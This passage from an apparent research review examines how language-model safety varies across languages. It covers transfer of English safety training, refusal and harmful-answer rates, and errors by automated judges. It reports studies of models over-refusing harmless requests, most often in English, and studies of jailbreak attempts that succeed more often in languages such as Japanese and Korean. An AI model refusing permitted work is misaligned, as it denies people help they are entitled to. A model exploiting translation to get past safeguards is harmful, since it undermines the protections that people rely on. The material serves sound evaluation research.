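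Adding one language to the English examples raised the median accuracy in that language by 9.3 points on tool use and 8.4 points on mathematics. Languages not in the training examples also improved, but only by 3.4 and 1.6 points. For Spanish and Japanese, a model trained on nine other languages always did at least as well, within the margin of error, as one trained on English and the language being tested. For low-resource languages, it matched that second model in only 62.5% of cases.

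A model trained on two languages gets twice as many examples as a model trained on English alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from language coverage. Dhaliwal and colleagues reduced this problem by training every model for up to six passes and keeping its best version. A control that added reworded English examples would have tested directly whether the extra training mattered.

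These results make it unlikely that machine-translated examples are generally useless in low-resource languages. Limited pretraining in those languages could still explain the Llama 2 results, because Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 had much more multilingual pretraining.

### How far English safety training carries

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that safety training in English can make models much less toxic in other languages, which suggests that missing examples are not the whole explanation. They trained six models on about 24,600 pairs of English texts, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same opening. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the harmless continuation more probable relative to the toxic one.

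They then had the models continue about 1,000 openings in each of 17 languages, 25 times per opening, and measured the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, that share fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, and the other four models also improved by large margins. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of their parameters.

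Li and colleagues also found a likely mechanism in mGPT, where 36 of about 197,000 neurons raised the probability of obscene or abusive words, often in several languages at once. English training made these neurons less active in all 17 languages. When the researchers turned the same neurons down without any training, average toxicity fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English training could therefore reduce toxicity in Spanish or Russian because the model uses some of the same neurons for toxic text in all three languages.

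However, this sharing depends on pretraining. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least and had the least text in mGPT's training data. Languages improved more when mGPT represented their sentences similarly to the English translations (a correlation of 0.73). These findings match the thin-pretraining prediction, but the toxicity scorer supports only high- and mid-resource languages, so the study can't show what would happen in Hausa or Igbo.

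Avoiding toxic text was also easier to transfer than refusal. It mainly requires a model to make certain words and themes less likely, whereas refusing a harmful request requires it to identify what the person wants, which may be much harder in a language it handles poorly. English training could therefore reduce toxic text in many languages without making refusals equally reliable.

Krasnodębska and colleagues studied refusals directly, in 12 European languages. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 in which other developers had disabled most refusals, then used DPO to teach the models to refuse again. Their dataset, RefusEU, has 2,889 training examples per language. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers in the six languages they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian):

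| Safety examples in | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| English | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| All 12 languages | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| All except English | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in both the larger and the smaller model. In the larger model, training on all 12 languages gave the best results, cutting the rate of harmful answers in Slovenian to 1.5%, compared with 19.8% after English-only training. In the smaller model, English alone did better than all 12 languages, although Krasnodębska and colleagues say that all 12 gave the best results for both models and conclude that English-only training is not enough.

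Even for the larger model, the advantage of training on all 12 languages could come from either the extra languages or the extra examples, because the 12-language training set was 12 times the size of the English-only one. Training on 34,668 English examples, the same total, would have separated the two explanations.

The researchers also trained the smaller model on each language separately with 2,889 examples, which allows a fairer comparison. In seven of the 11 languages other than English, English examples led to fewer harmful answers than examples in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the rate of harmful answers was 6.2% after training in English and 8.1% after training in Latvian. The differences are often small and each figure comes from a single run, but there is no sign that examples in the language itself generally work better than English ones.

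Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. After training in Latvian, the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests. Each model was trained on examples in only one language, so the lack of examples in the test language can't explain why English examples transferred so much better than Latvian ones. Limited pretraining in Latvian could explain the difference.

Two features of the experiment may make English training look more effective than it is. Disabling refusals probably didn't erase everything that Meta's original safety tuning had taught the models, so the English examples might have restored a mechanism that already worked in Latvian, which would be easier than creating one. The English-only 8-billion-parameter model also often stopped answering in the user's language. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and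 Slovenian.

Even the "low-resource" languages in this study are official languages of the European Union with large amounts of text online, so results for Polish or Latvian may not apply to Kamba.

### Gaps that run in opposite directions

The most extensive data come from *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026). Its dataset, MSafeTemp, contains harmful requests in up to 60 languages, along with harmless requests in nearly the same wording. The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

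They tested eight released models on requests based on HarmBench, an English collection of harmful requests. "English" in the table is the original wording, and "translated" is an average over versions in the 60 languages. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Harmful answers: English | Harmful answers: translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
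| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 10.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 25.1 |

Olmo, from the American institute Ai2, gave harmful answers to none of the English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama did better on the translations than on the English originals. Since the models faced the same requests, the size and direction of the gap must depend on how each developer built and trained the model, not only on the languages.

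Olmo's gap is well established and also appeared on a second set of 500 requests, with figures of 2.8% in English and 10.7% in translation. Llama's reversed gap is less certain. Its English figure comes from only 200 requests, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 18.0%, and the difference was much smaller on the second set, at 6.7% against 5.6%. Llama may also appear safer in other languages partly because it misunderstood some requests.

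The team reworded the requests as well as translating them, so the comparison mixes the two effects. For some models, they also tested English requests reworded in the same way. A smaller Olmo model with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 1.3% of these and to 21.5% of the requests in other languages, so rewording doesn't explain Olmo's gap between languages.

Neuwinger and colleagues also made versions of the requests that refer to local groups, institutions and events. These usually led to slightly fewer harmful answers than plain translations, but the harmful answers often came from different requests. In a closer test of two models, where only the local references changed, fewer than half of the requests that led to a harmful answer in either version did so in both. A test made only of translations can therefore estimate the overall rate of harmful answers fairly well but miss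 many specific failures.

### Safety training in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues then used part of MSafeTemp to train smaller models, first with supervised tuning and then with DPO. About a quarter of the supervised training mix was safety data in 44 languages, made up of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. The rest was general instruction data. These are the results before and after both stages, in percent:

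| Model | Harmful answers outside English | Harmless requests refused: English | Harmless requests refused: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 20.8 → 6.2 | 10.3 → 6.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 33.0 → 7.7 | 23.2 → 6.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 10.3 → 10.1 | 2.7 → 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 6.4 → 5.8 | 4.5 → 5.3 |

Before this training, all four models refused more harmless requests in English than in other languages, although the difference for Llama could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern in the Swahili comparison. After the training, the difference almost disappeared in three models and reversed in Olmo. The tokenizer and pretraining stayed the same, so neither can explain the change. A gap in over-refusal can therefore depend heavily on safety tuning.

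The measured over-refusal rates are probably too high. Safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample and agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of the refusals were reasonable. Labeling errors are not enough reason to dismiss Olmo's increase from 2.7% to 19.8%, because the increase is large and the labels were the same before and after training.

The training also lowered scores in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama's score fell from 84.0% to 68.5% and the first Apertus model's from 63.3% to 51.4%. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data was partly to blame. If so, better data could reduce the loss without removing the safety examples.

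**Languages without examples.** The HarmBench test covers 16 languages that were not in the safety data, which makes it possible to check whether a language needs its own examples. These are the percentages of harmful answers to the translated requests:

| Model | 43 languages with examples | 16 languages without |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
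| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |

After fine-tuning, responses in the languages without safety examples were almost as safe as those in the other languages. Similarity to the training languages can't fully explain this. Some of the languages without examples, such as Galician and Bosnian, have close relatives in the training data, but Basque and Georgian do not, and Apertus's rate of unsafe responses in both fell from 13.7% to under 2%.

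Hausa improved less. Its rate in Apertus fell from 11.1% to 6.9%, while the rate for Swahili, which had training examples, fell from 13.9% to 1.4%. Hausa's rate also stayed above the average for untrained languages in Olmo and Llama. Either explanation would fit this pattern, since Hausa had no safety examples in this training and probably little pretraining text.

Safety training in a language didn't always make the model's answers in that language safer. Amharic was one of the 43 trained languages, but Olmo's rate of harmful answers in it rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Perhaps the original model wrote Amharic too poorly to give harmful advice, and the training made its answers more coherent before it made them safe.

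Many languages improved without any examples, so missing examples can't fully explain weak safety. But all the models learned from 44 languages, and the researchers never trained a matching model on English alone, so the result doesn't show that English examples would have been enough. They also used only one random seed, so small differences between the groups may be due to chance.

Earlier safety tuning is a smaller concern here than in the RefusEU experiment. Neuwinger and colleagues repeated the training on a version of Apertus that had only been pretrained. Afterward, it gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests, compared with 1.4% for the version with earlier instruction and safety training, so the new examples didn't need an existing refusal mechanism to work.

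They also tested a public model trained on RefusEU, using requests from another collection. It gave almost no harmful answers, even in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are not in the RefusEU data. The safety training may have transferred to these languages, or the model may have learned to refuse nearly everything. Because RefusEU's examples reward only refusals, the model also needs to be tested on harmless requests to distinguish between these explanations.

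### Refusal signals inside the model

Researchers can also study transfer by looking at a model's internal activity. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers as it processes a request. Earlier research found that these lists differ consistently between harmful and harmless English requests, and that this difference is closely tied to refusal. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this English signal appears when the requests are in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili.

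For English, they averaged the lists over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones, giving $r_{en}$. They did the same for each other language $L$, giving $r_L$. The share of the English signal that the language retains is

$$\text{retained}=100\times\frac{r_{en}\cdot r_L}{r_{en}\cdot r_{en}}$$

A value of 100 means harmful requests in language $L$ shift the model's activity along the English direction as far as English ones do. A value of 0 means no shift in that direction, and a negative value means a shift the opposite way.

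The paper reports results for the four languages in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Literally translated requests retained less than 10% of the English signal in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and six of the values were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Native speakers who read the outputs also found that Llama refused more appropriately in Swahili than in the other African languages.

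Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models understand harmful requests but fail to connect them to refusal. In one example, Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent Swahili, which supports their explanation in that case. As more general evidence, they report that literal translations and locally adapted versions of the requests produced nearly identical signals, with similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. But both signals are calculated by subtracting the same average for harmless requests, and the two versions have similar content in the same language, so the signals could look alike even if the model had understood neither version.

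Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, not causal. They only measured activity, whereas Li and colleagues changed particular neurons and watched the output change, so they could show that those neurons affected toxicity. Oppong and colleagues also name the tokenizer as a possible confound, especially for Amharic, which it splits into many small fragments. That splitting, rather than a failure of safety training to transfer, could explain the weak signal.

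Other evidence suggests that transfer from English is possible. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the English refusal signal also works in low-resource languages, while signals taken from languages with weak safety training do not.

Developers hadn't specifically safety-tuned these models in any of the four African languages, and the models had probably seen little text in them during pretraining. Either gap could explain the weak signals that Oppong and colleagues found. Separating the two explanations would require a language with only one of these gaps. The team wanted to include a language with moderate pretraining and its own safety tuning, but they say that no open model of this size offers a suitable one.

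## Safety tests of released models in many languages

With enough requests, outside testers can establish that a released model refuses less often in Swahili than in another language. They can't tell why from the test alone, because only the developer knows how the model was trained. The cause could be missing safety examples in Swahili, too little Swahili pretraining data, or a bad translation of the test.

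The filters around commercial products are another possible cause. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, leaves open whether weaker safety in other languages comes from the models, the filters or both. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) To find out, testers would have to examine the model and the finished product separately.

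### Two models in ten languages

Safety institutes and government offices from nine members of an international network, led by Singapore, jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in the months before February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for "Model A" and "Model B" without identifying which is which.

The full test had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and "jailbreaking", which here meant attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. A third language model judged the answers, and speakers of each language then checked its judgments. An answer counted as acceptable, whether or not it was a refusal, if it was relevant and gave no help with anything harmful.

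By the human verdicts, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable on average. Most languages did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. The averages hide larger differences that run in both directions. In French, the overall gap was only about 1 point, but the models did 8 to 10 points worse than in English on jailbreaking and 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy questions. English was also well behind the best language on privacy as a whole, by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B. (Neuwinger and colleagues likewise found that English is not always the safest language.)

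Jailbreaking produced the clearest gaps between languages. In Japan's own run of the test, jailbreak attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. In the Korean test, 98 attempts succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English. Differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, even though most languages had a single run. Swahili results differed between the two models by up to 31 points in some categories, so they depend heavily on how each developer built its model.

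Refusal rates are harder to interpret, because a low rate doesn't necessarily mean harmful answers. Some prompts were harmless, and a model can also respond safely by giving general information or suggesting a legal alternative. Both models refused about 60% of the French prompts, and over 80% of the other French answers were acceptable. On a shared set of 400 prompts, the two models refused 38% and 56% in Japanese, and 44% and 23% in Mandarin. Vij and colleagues also found that the models avoided a direct "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it can seem impolite. Counting only explicit refusals would therefore make the models look less safe in these languages than they are, and overstate the gap with English.

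The test was not the same in every language. The Cantonese and Farsi versions had no jailbreaking prompts, the category in which the models did worst, so a simple average would overstate the models' safety in those two languages compared with the others.

The models also often answered in a different language from the prompt. One model replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts and entirely in Mandarin to another 42%. When prompted in Telugu, one model answered in English more than three quarters of the time. A model that switches to English may look safer than it would be for someone who needs an answer in their own language. When Nawal and colleagues gave four commercial models English requests and translated web pages, 50.3% of the answers were harmful if the models had to write in English, and 57.4% if they had to write in the language of the page. Most of the increase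 was in Chinese and Hindi.

### Judges that miss more in some languages

Human checking changed the results of the joint exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported in its first account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), that the automated results had looked fairly similar across languages. Human reviewers then found errors in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

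In the full results, the judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. These figures seem to combine disagreements about whether an answer was acceptable with disagreements about whether it was a refusal. In French, the judge agreed with people about acceptability 97% of the time, but on two of the three sets of prompts it disagreed with them in 8% of cases about whether an answer was a refusal.

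The Japanese team published enough detail to separate the two. These are the numbers of answers given each label, out of 400 for each model:

| | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| First model: refusals | 67 | 152 |
| First model: unacceptable | 41 | 81 |
| Second model: refusals | 150 | 224 |
| Second model: unacceptable | 11 | 30 |

The judge missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and almost two thirds of the second's. It never rejected an answer that people accepted. Its most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

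If a judge misses more harmful answers in Japanese than in English, the gap in harm looks smaller than it is. If the same judge also misses more Japanese refusals in the same test, the gap in refusals looks larger than it is.

The errors also differ between languages. In Farsi, the judge usually detected a refusal only when it came at the start of an answer, although Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. In Swahili, the judge labelled more answers as refusals than people did, and it marked some safe answers as unsafe. A single correction for all non-English languages would not work, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's advice to validate a judge separately in each language.

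The real error rates may be higher than the published ones because the annotators could see the judge's verdict while forming their own and may have leaned towards it. Some languages also had only one annotator. An English and a French annotator gave different verdicts on two answers with similar content because they disagreed about how much detail made an answer usable. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. The rest, under 20%, may come from the annotators.

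### Misunderstanding that passes for safety

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't do much to help with it. If its answer is irrelevant, a judge that checks only for harm will label it harmless, as it would a refusal. The Telugu annotator in the joint exercise noted that many answers counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question.

Nawal and colleagues gave ten models 296 harmful requests in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Each request came with a link to a web page, which the model could choose to fetch before answering. In a separate test without web pages, the models had to write an English summary of each request's goal. The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified the goal of 99.2% of the requests in English, compared with 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole,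 depending on the language.

These small models also gave harmful answers less often in those four languages, at an average rate of 52.7% compared with 64.3% in English. All harm rates in this experiment cover only requests for which the model fetched the page. The smallest Llama model's rate was 40% in English and 11% in Swahili, so it would seem much safer in Swahili if judged by harm alone.

To see what the harmless answers contained, Nawal and colleagues had a language model sort them into four groups:

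- A **genuine refusal** rejects the task or offers a safe alternative.
- A **language deflection** declines because of difficulty with the language.
- A **realisation failure** is generic, mistaken or incoherent text that doesn't do what the request asked.
- A **harm-like** answer is at least partly harmful, although the first judge had labelled it harmless.

The table shows the results for the small models when the request was in English but the web page and the required answer were in another language. The figures are percentages of the answers that the first judge had labelled harmless:

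| Type of answer | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine refusal | 50.5 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 25.0 |
| Language deflection | 8.4 | 25.7 | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| Realisation failure | 28.4 | 39.0 | 69.6 | 54.7 |
| Harm-like | 12.6 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

In Igbo, fewer than one in ten of these "harmless" answers were refusals. For the four commercial models, the share was between 77% and 91% in each of these languages.

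The same thing happened when the request was in another language. The small models' estimated rate of realisation failure rose from 8.2% of all answers in English to 22.0% in the four lower-resource languages, while refusals stayed near 25%. Excluding requests about copyrighted text, the rate of harm hardly changed for requests the models had understood (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages). It fell from 63.8% to 53.7% for requests they had not understood, so the apparent improvement in safety came mainly from misunderstanding.

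No human checked the four-way sorting, and some vague answers may have been attempts to withhold help. If no vague answers are counted as failures, the combined share of deflections and failures in Igbo and Swahili falls from 79.2% to 62.5%, still a majority.

The commercial models understood the requests much better, so misunderstanding does not hide the gap between languages. Among requests for which they had also fetched the page in English, their rate of harmful answers was 45.2% in English and between 66.0% and 83.9% in the other languages. The rate was also higher in Chinese, which has an enormous amount of text online, so a lack of pretraining data is an unlikely explanation there. Safety-tuning coverage is a more plausible explanation, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

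**The opposite error.** Counting refusals instead of harmful answers doesn't solve the problem, because an incoherent answer then counts as a failure to refuse. *SomaliBench Eval* shows how much this matters. It gave four open models 100 plainly worded harmful requests in English and Somali, and sorted the answers into three groups:

| Model | English: refused | English: complied | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear |
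|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |

No English answer was unclear. Aya's refusals fell from 83 in English to 5 in Somali, and its harmful answers fell from 17 to 4. These drops are little evidence about safety, because 91 of its 100 Somali answers were unusable. Gemma's results are better evidence of a real gap, because it complied with ten Somali requests and no English ones, and nine of those ten answers were coherent Somali.

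A test with 50 harmless Somali prompts supports this reading. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of them, Aya and Llama to 2% each, and Qwen to none. Aya refused 34% of these prompts, compared with 5% of the harmful ones. The two tests used different prompts and mostly different graders, but the contrast suggests that Aya's refusals in Somali had little to do with whether a prompt was harmful.

Other features of the test probably exaggerate the refusal gap. The English prompts come from well-known benchmarks that the models may have seen in training, whereas the Somali translations were new. Three of the models ran in a compressed form that may damage their Somali more than their English. One person translated the prompts, labelled the answers that the judge declined to assess, and checked a sample of the judge's other labels. This person's labels matched the judge's on all 74 answers compared,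 but that mostly shows that refusals and gibberish are easy to tell apart.

The tokenizer only weakly explains the differences between models. All four models split a Somali word into 2.2 to 2.5 tokens on average, compared with about 1.1 for an English word. Gemma used the fewest tokens per Somali word and refused most often, but Aya used the second fewest and refused least often.

### Refusals of harmless requests

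Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied over-refusal in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*. Their test, MORBench, has 8,400 harmless prompts in seven languages that look as if they might be harmful. One example asks for a humorous picture of a politician that respects the politician's rights. These are the percentages of prompts that three sizes of Llama 2 refused:

| Model size | English | Chinese | Italian | French | Japanese |
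|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 61 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| 13 billion | 33 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 70 billion | 36 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Pan and colleagues point to the higher refusal rates in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French, "indicating that language-specific safety tuning or coverage is uneven". They suggest that models are more cautious in languages with sparse safety training. But they did not measure safety tuning in any language, and their results fit this explanation badly. Llama 2's pretraining text was about 90% English, and its safety examples were probably mostly English too, yet it refused far more harmless prompts in English than in any other language in the table. The two smaller models also refused at least as many prompts in French as in Chinese.

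The opposite explanation fits better. Extensive safety tuning in English may teach a model to react to alarming words even when their use is harmless, and this habit may carry over only partly to other languages. Coverage could then be uneven, as Pan and colleagues say, but with the opposite effect. Poor comprehension would also fit, since a model can't overreact to a Japanese phrase it doesn't recognise as alarming.

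Differences between the prompts are another possible cause, because a language model wrote MORBench's prompts separately in each language instead of translating a single set. Pan and colleagues then kept the prompts most likely to provoke refusals. They had fewer candidates in Chinese and Japanese, so the prompts they chose in those languages may be less likely to provoke them, which would make over-refusal look lower than it is. An automatic filter removed harmful prompts, but if it missed more of them in one language, correct refusals there would count as over-refusals and make the rate look higher than it is.

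Over-refusal can also be more common in low-resource languages. *HealMed* (2026) counts explicit refusals among 400 answers per language to medical questions in nine languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused no questions in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused none in these three languages, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none in any of the nine. The HealMed team warns that providers' policies may explain some of the differences, so GPT-4o's extra refusals may not come from the model itself.

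### Translation errors and foreign examples

Errors in even good machine translations can affect the results. Medical experts rated *HealMed*'s machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, then corrected them. *HealMed* tested 14 models on both versions of the multiple-choice and text-comparison questions. The corrections moved accuracy up or down by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. On the corrected questions, average accuracy was still lower than in English, by 5.9 points in Thai, 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. Translation errors could therefore create or hide a gap the size of the Thai one, but their effect is too small to explain the Zulu gap.

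The bias was more consistent on questions with written answers, where scores were lower on the corrected version in 18 of 24 combinations of language and question set. The HealMed team suspects that the AI judge gives higher scores to the literal wording of machine translation. If so, a machine-translated test would inflate scores in other languages and understate their gap with English.

How a translation error biases a safety test depends on the error. Vij and colleagues give an example in which the English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting and the Malay one used *menyalin*, "to copy". A model that helps only in Malay may be responding to a more innocent request, so scoring this as a weaker safeguard overstates the gap between the languages. If a translation makes a request incomprehensible, the model is more likely to give an irrelevant answer, which lowers the rates of both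 harm and refusal. Translation errors can also add refusals that are unrelated to safety. In another Malay prompt, the translator changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo", and the model declined to translate it into Spanish because it wasn't an English word.

Nawal and colleagues found that models agreed to fetch a web page for a harmful request 27.5 points more often in Igbo than in English. To see how much translation contributed to this difference, they kept only the translations that passed their strictest check for meaning, and the difference was still 23.3 points. However, language models did the checking, and the team could not find suitable native speakers to review the requests.

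A correct translation can still describe a situation that makes little sense to the person or model reading it. Some privacy prompts in the joint exercise were about people at Japanese schools, and the Telugu versions were translated from English translations. One model misread a student's name and school as "Atmakur Kuvata Bank High School" and then declined to give private information. The answer counted as safe even though the model had not understood whom the question was about, and such mistakes make a model look safer in a language than it is.

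Local law can also change the right answer. The Cantonese annotator, who judged answers from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Helping someone copy it there would be legal, so a scorer who followed the original answer key would count a harmless answer as harmful and overstate the gap.

Translated tests also leave out harms that have no English counterpart. If a model handles those harms badly, even an accurately translated test will understate the danger to people who use the model in the target language. Finding such failures requires prompts written by people who live where the language is spoken, but those prompts have no exact English equivalent for comparison.

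## Repeating the comparison at different sampling settings

Most multilingual tests run each prompt once in each language, at a single sampling setting, so a gap between languages may be due to chance or depend on the setting. In the two main studies that repeated the prompts and varied the settings, randomness did not explain the gap. But a setting can affect one language much more than another, and turning off the randomness does not make the comparison between languages fair.

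### One setting, two tokenizations

At each step, a model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$. The software divides the scores by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$P_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}=\frac{P_i(1)^{1/T}}{\sum_j P_j(1)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which is equivalent to greedy decoding.

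Top-p then keeps the smallest set $N$ of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and rescales those:

$$P'_i=\frac{P_i}{\sum_{j\in N}P_j}\ \text{ if } i\in N,\qquad P'_i=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Both formulas apply to tokens, so their effect on words depends on how the tokenizer splits them. Suppose a model is about to write one of three words, A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. One tokenizer has a single token for each word. Another splits B and C into two tokens each, and the first token is the same for both, as it would be for "shakes" and "shoes" if the tokenizer split them after "sh". That shared token has a probability of 0.4, and once the model has written it, B and C are equally likely. These are the chances of each word, in percent:

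| Setting | One token per word: A, B, C | B and C share a first token: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60, 20, 20 | 60, 20, 20 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 81.8, 9.1, 9.1 | 69.2, 15.4, 15.4 |
| Temperature 2 | 46.4, 26.8, 26.8 | 55.1, 22.5, 22.5 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.75 | 75, 25, 0 | 60, 20, 20 |

If a model gives words A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises A's probability to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.818 when each word is a single token, but only to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692 when B and C share a first token. At temperature 1 with top-p set to 0.75, the first tokenizer keeps only A and one of the other words, because together they pass the threshold. The second tokenizer keeps all three.

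Greedy decoding can produce a different word depending on how the tokenizer splits the candidates. If words A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and each is one token, greedy decoding picks A. But if B and C share a first token, that token has a probability of 0.6, so greedy decoding picks it instead of A.

The two tokenizations are guaranteed to give the same word probabilities only at temperature 1 with top-p switched off, because the software then samples from the model's own probabilities. This assumes that the model gives each word the same probability however the tokenizer splits it, which is only roughly true of real models. Temperature 0, which researchers often choose to isolate the effect of language, can turn a difference in tokenization into a different answer.

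### Long answers and output limits

A small risk of error at each sampled token adds up over a long answer. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being an error, the chance of at least one error in $n$ tokens is $1-0.999^n$, which is 9.5% for 100 tokens and 25.9% for 300. By this calculation, if the same content takes 100 tokens in English and 300 in another language, the other language would have nearly three times as many faulty answers.

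The real difference is probably smaller. The later pieces of a split word are often easy to guess, so the risk per token should be lower than for whole words. Errors are also not independent. A model that has made one mistake continues from it and may make more, so the same number of errors would fall in fewer answers. Comparing languages would therefore require measuring the risk per word or sentence, not assuming that it is the same for each token.

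A limit on answer length affects error counts in the opposite direction. With the o200k tokenizer, Odia needs about five times as many tokens as English, so a limit of 100 tokens cuts off an Odia answer after roughly as much content as 20 tokens of English. The shorter excerpt may look cleaner because it has less room for visible errors. But if the test requires a final answer after some reasoning, the model may run out of tokens before reaching it and score worse in Odia. A limit could also hide refusals in a language such as Farsi, where they often begin with an explanation.

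Average figures can hide how often runs hit the token limit. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026), the large Qwen3 model hit a limit of 4,096 tokens in 0.61% of its runs overall, but in 21.6% of its runs on one set of long planning tasks in 23 languages. Comparing runs with different limits also distorted the results. Giving the runs the same limit raised the estimated difference between languages from about 0.06 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

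### Words in the wrong language

Sometimes a model uses a language the user didn't ask for, for instance by inserting an English word into a Japanese sentence. Researchers call this **language confusion**. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic study, gives a small example of how temperature and top-p can combine to cause it.

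In the example, a model has to continue "the quick brown". Its candidates are "fox" (with a score of 0.75), "dog" (0.20), "cube" (−0.10), the Chinese word for "fox" (−0.20) and "after" (−0.30). At temperature 0.3, "fox" has a probability of 77.5%, so a top-p of 0.75 leaves it as the only candidate. At temperature 1, "fox" falls to 36.5%, and the same top-p keeps four candidates. The fourth is the Chinese word, which now has a 16.2% chance of appearing.

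Marchisio and colleagues then tested Command R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, at several temperatures with top-p fixed at 0.75. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained no stray English words, leaving out answers with whole lines in the wrong language:

| Temperature | Arabic | Hindi | Korean | Russian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 96.9 | 95.9 |
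| 0.3 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| 0.7 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 93.9 | 93.0 | 91.8 | 90.3 |
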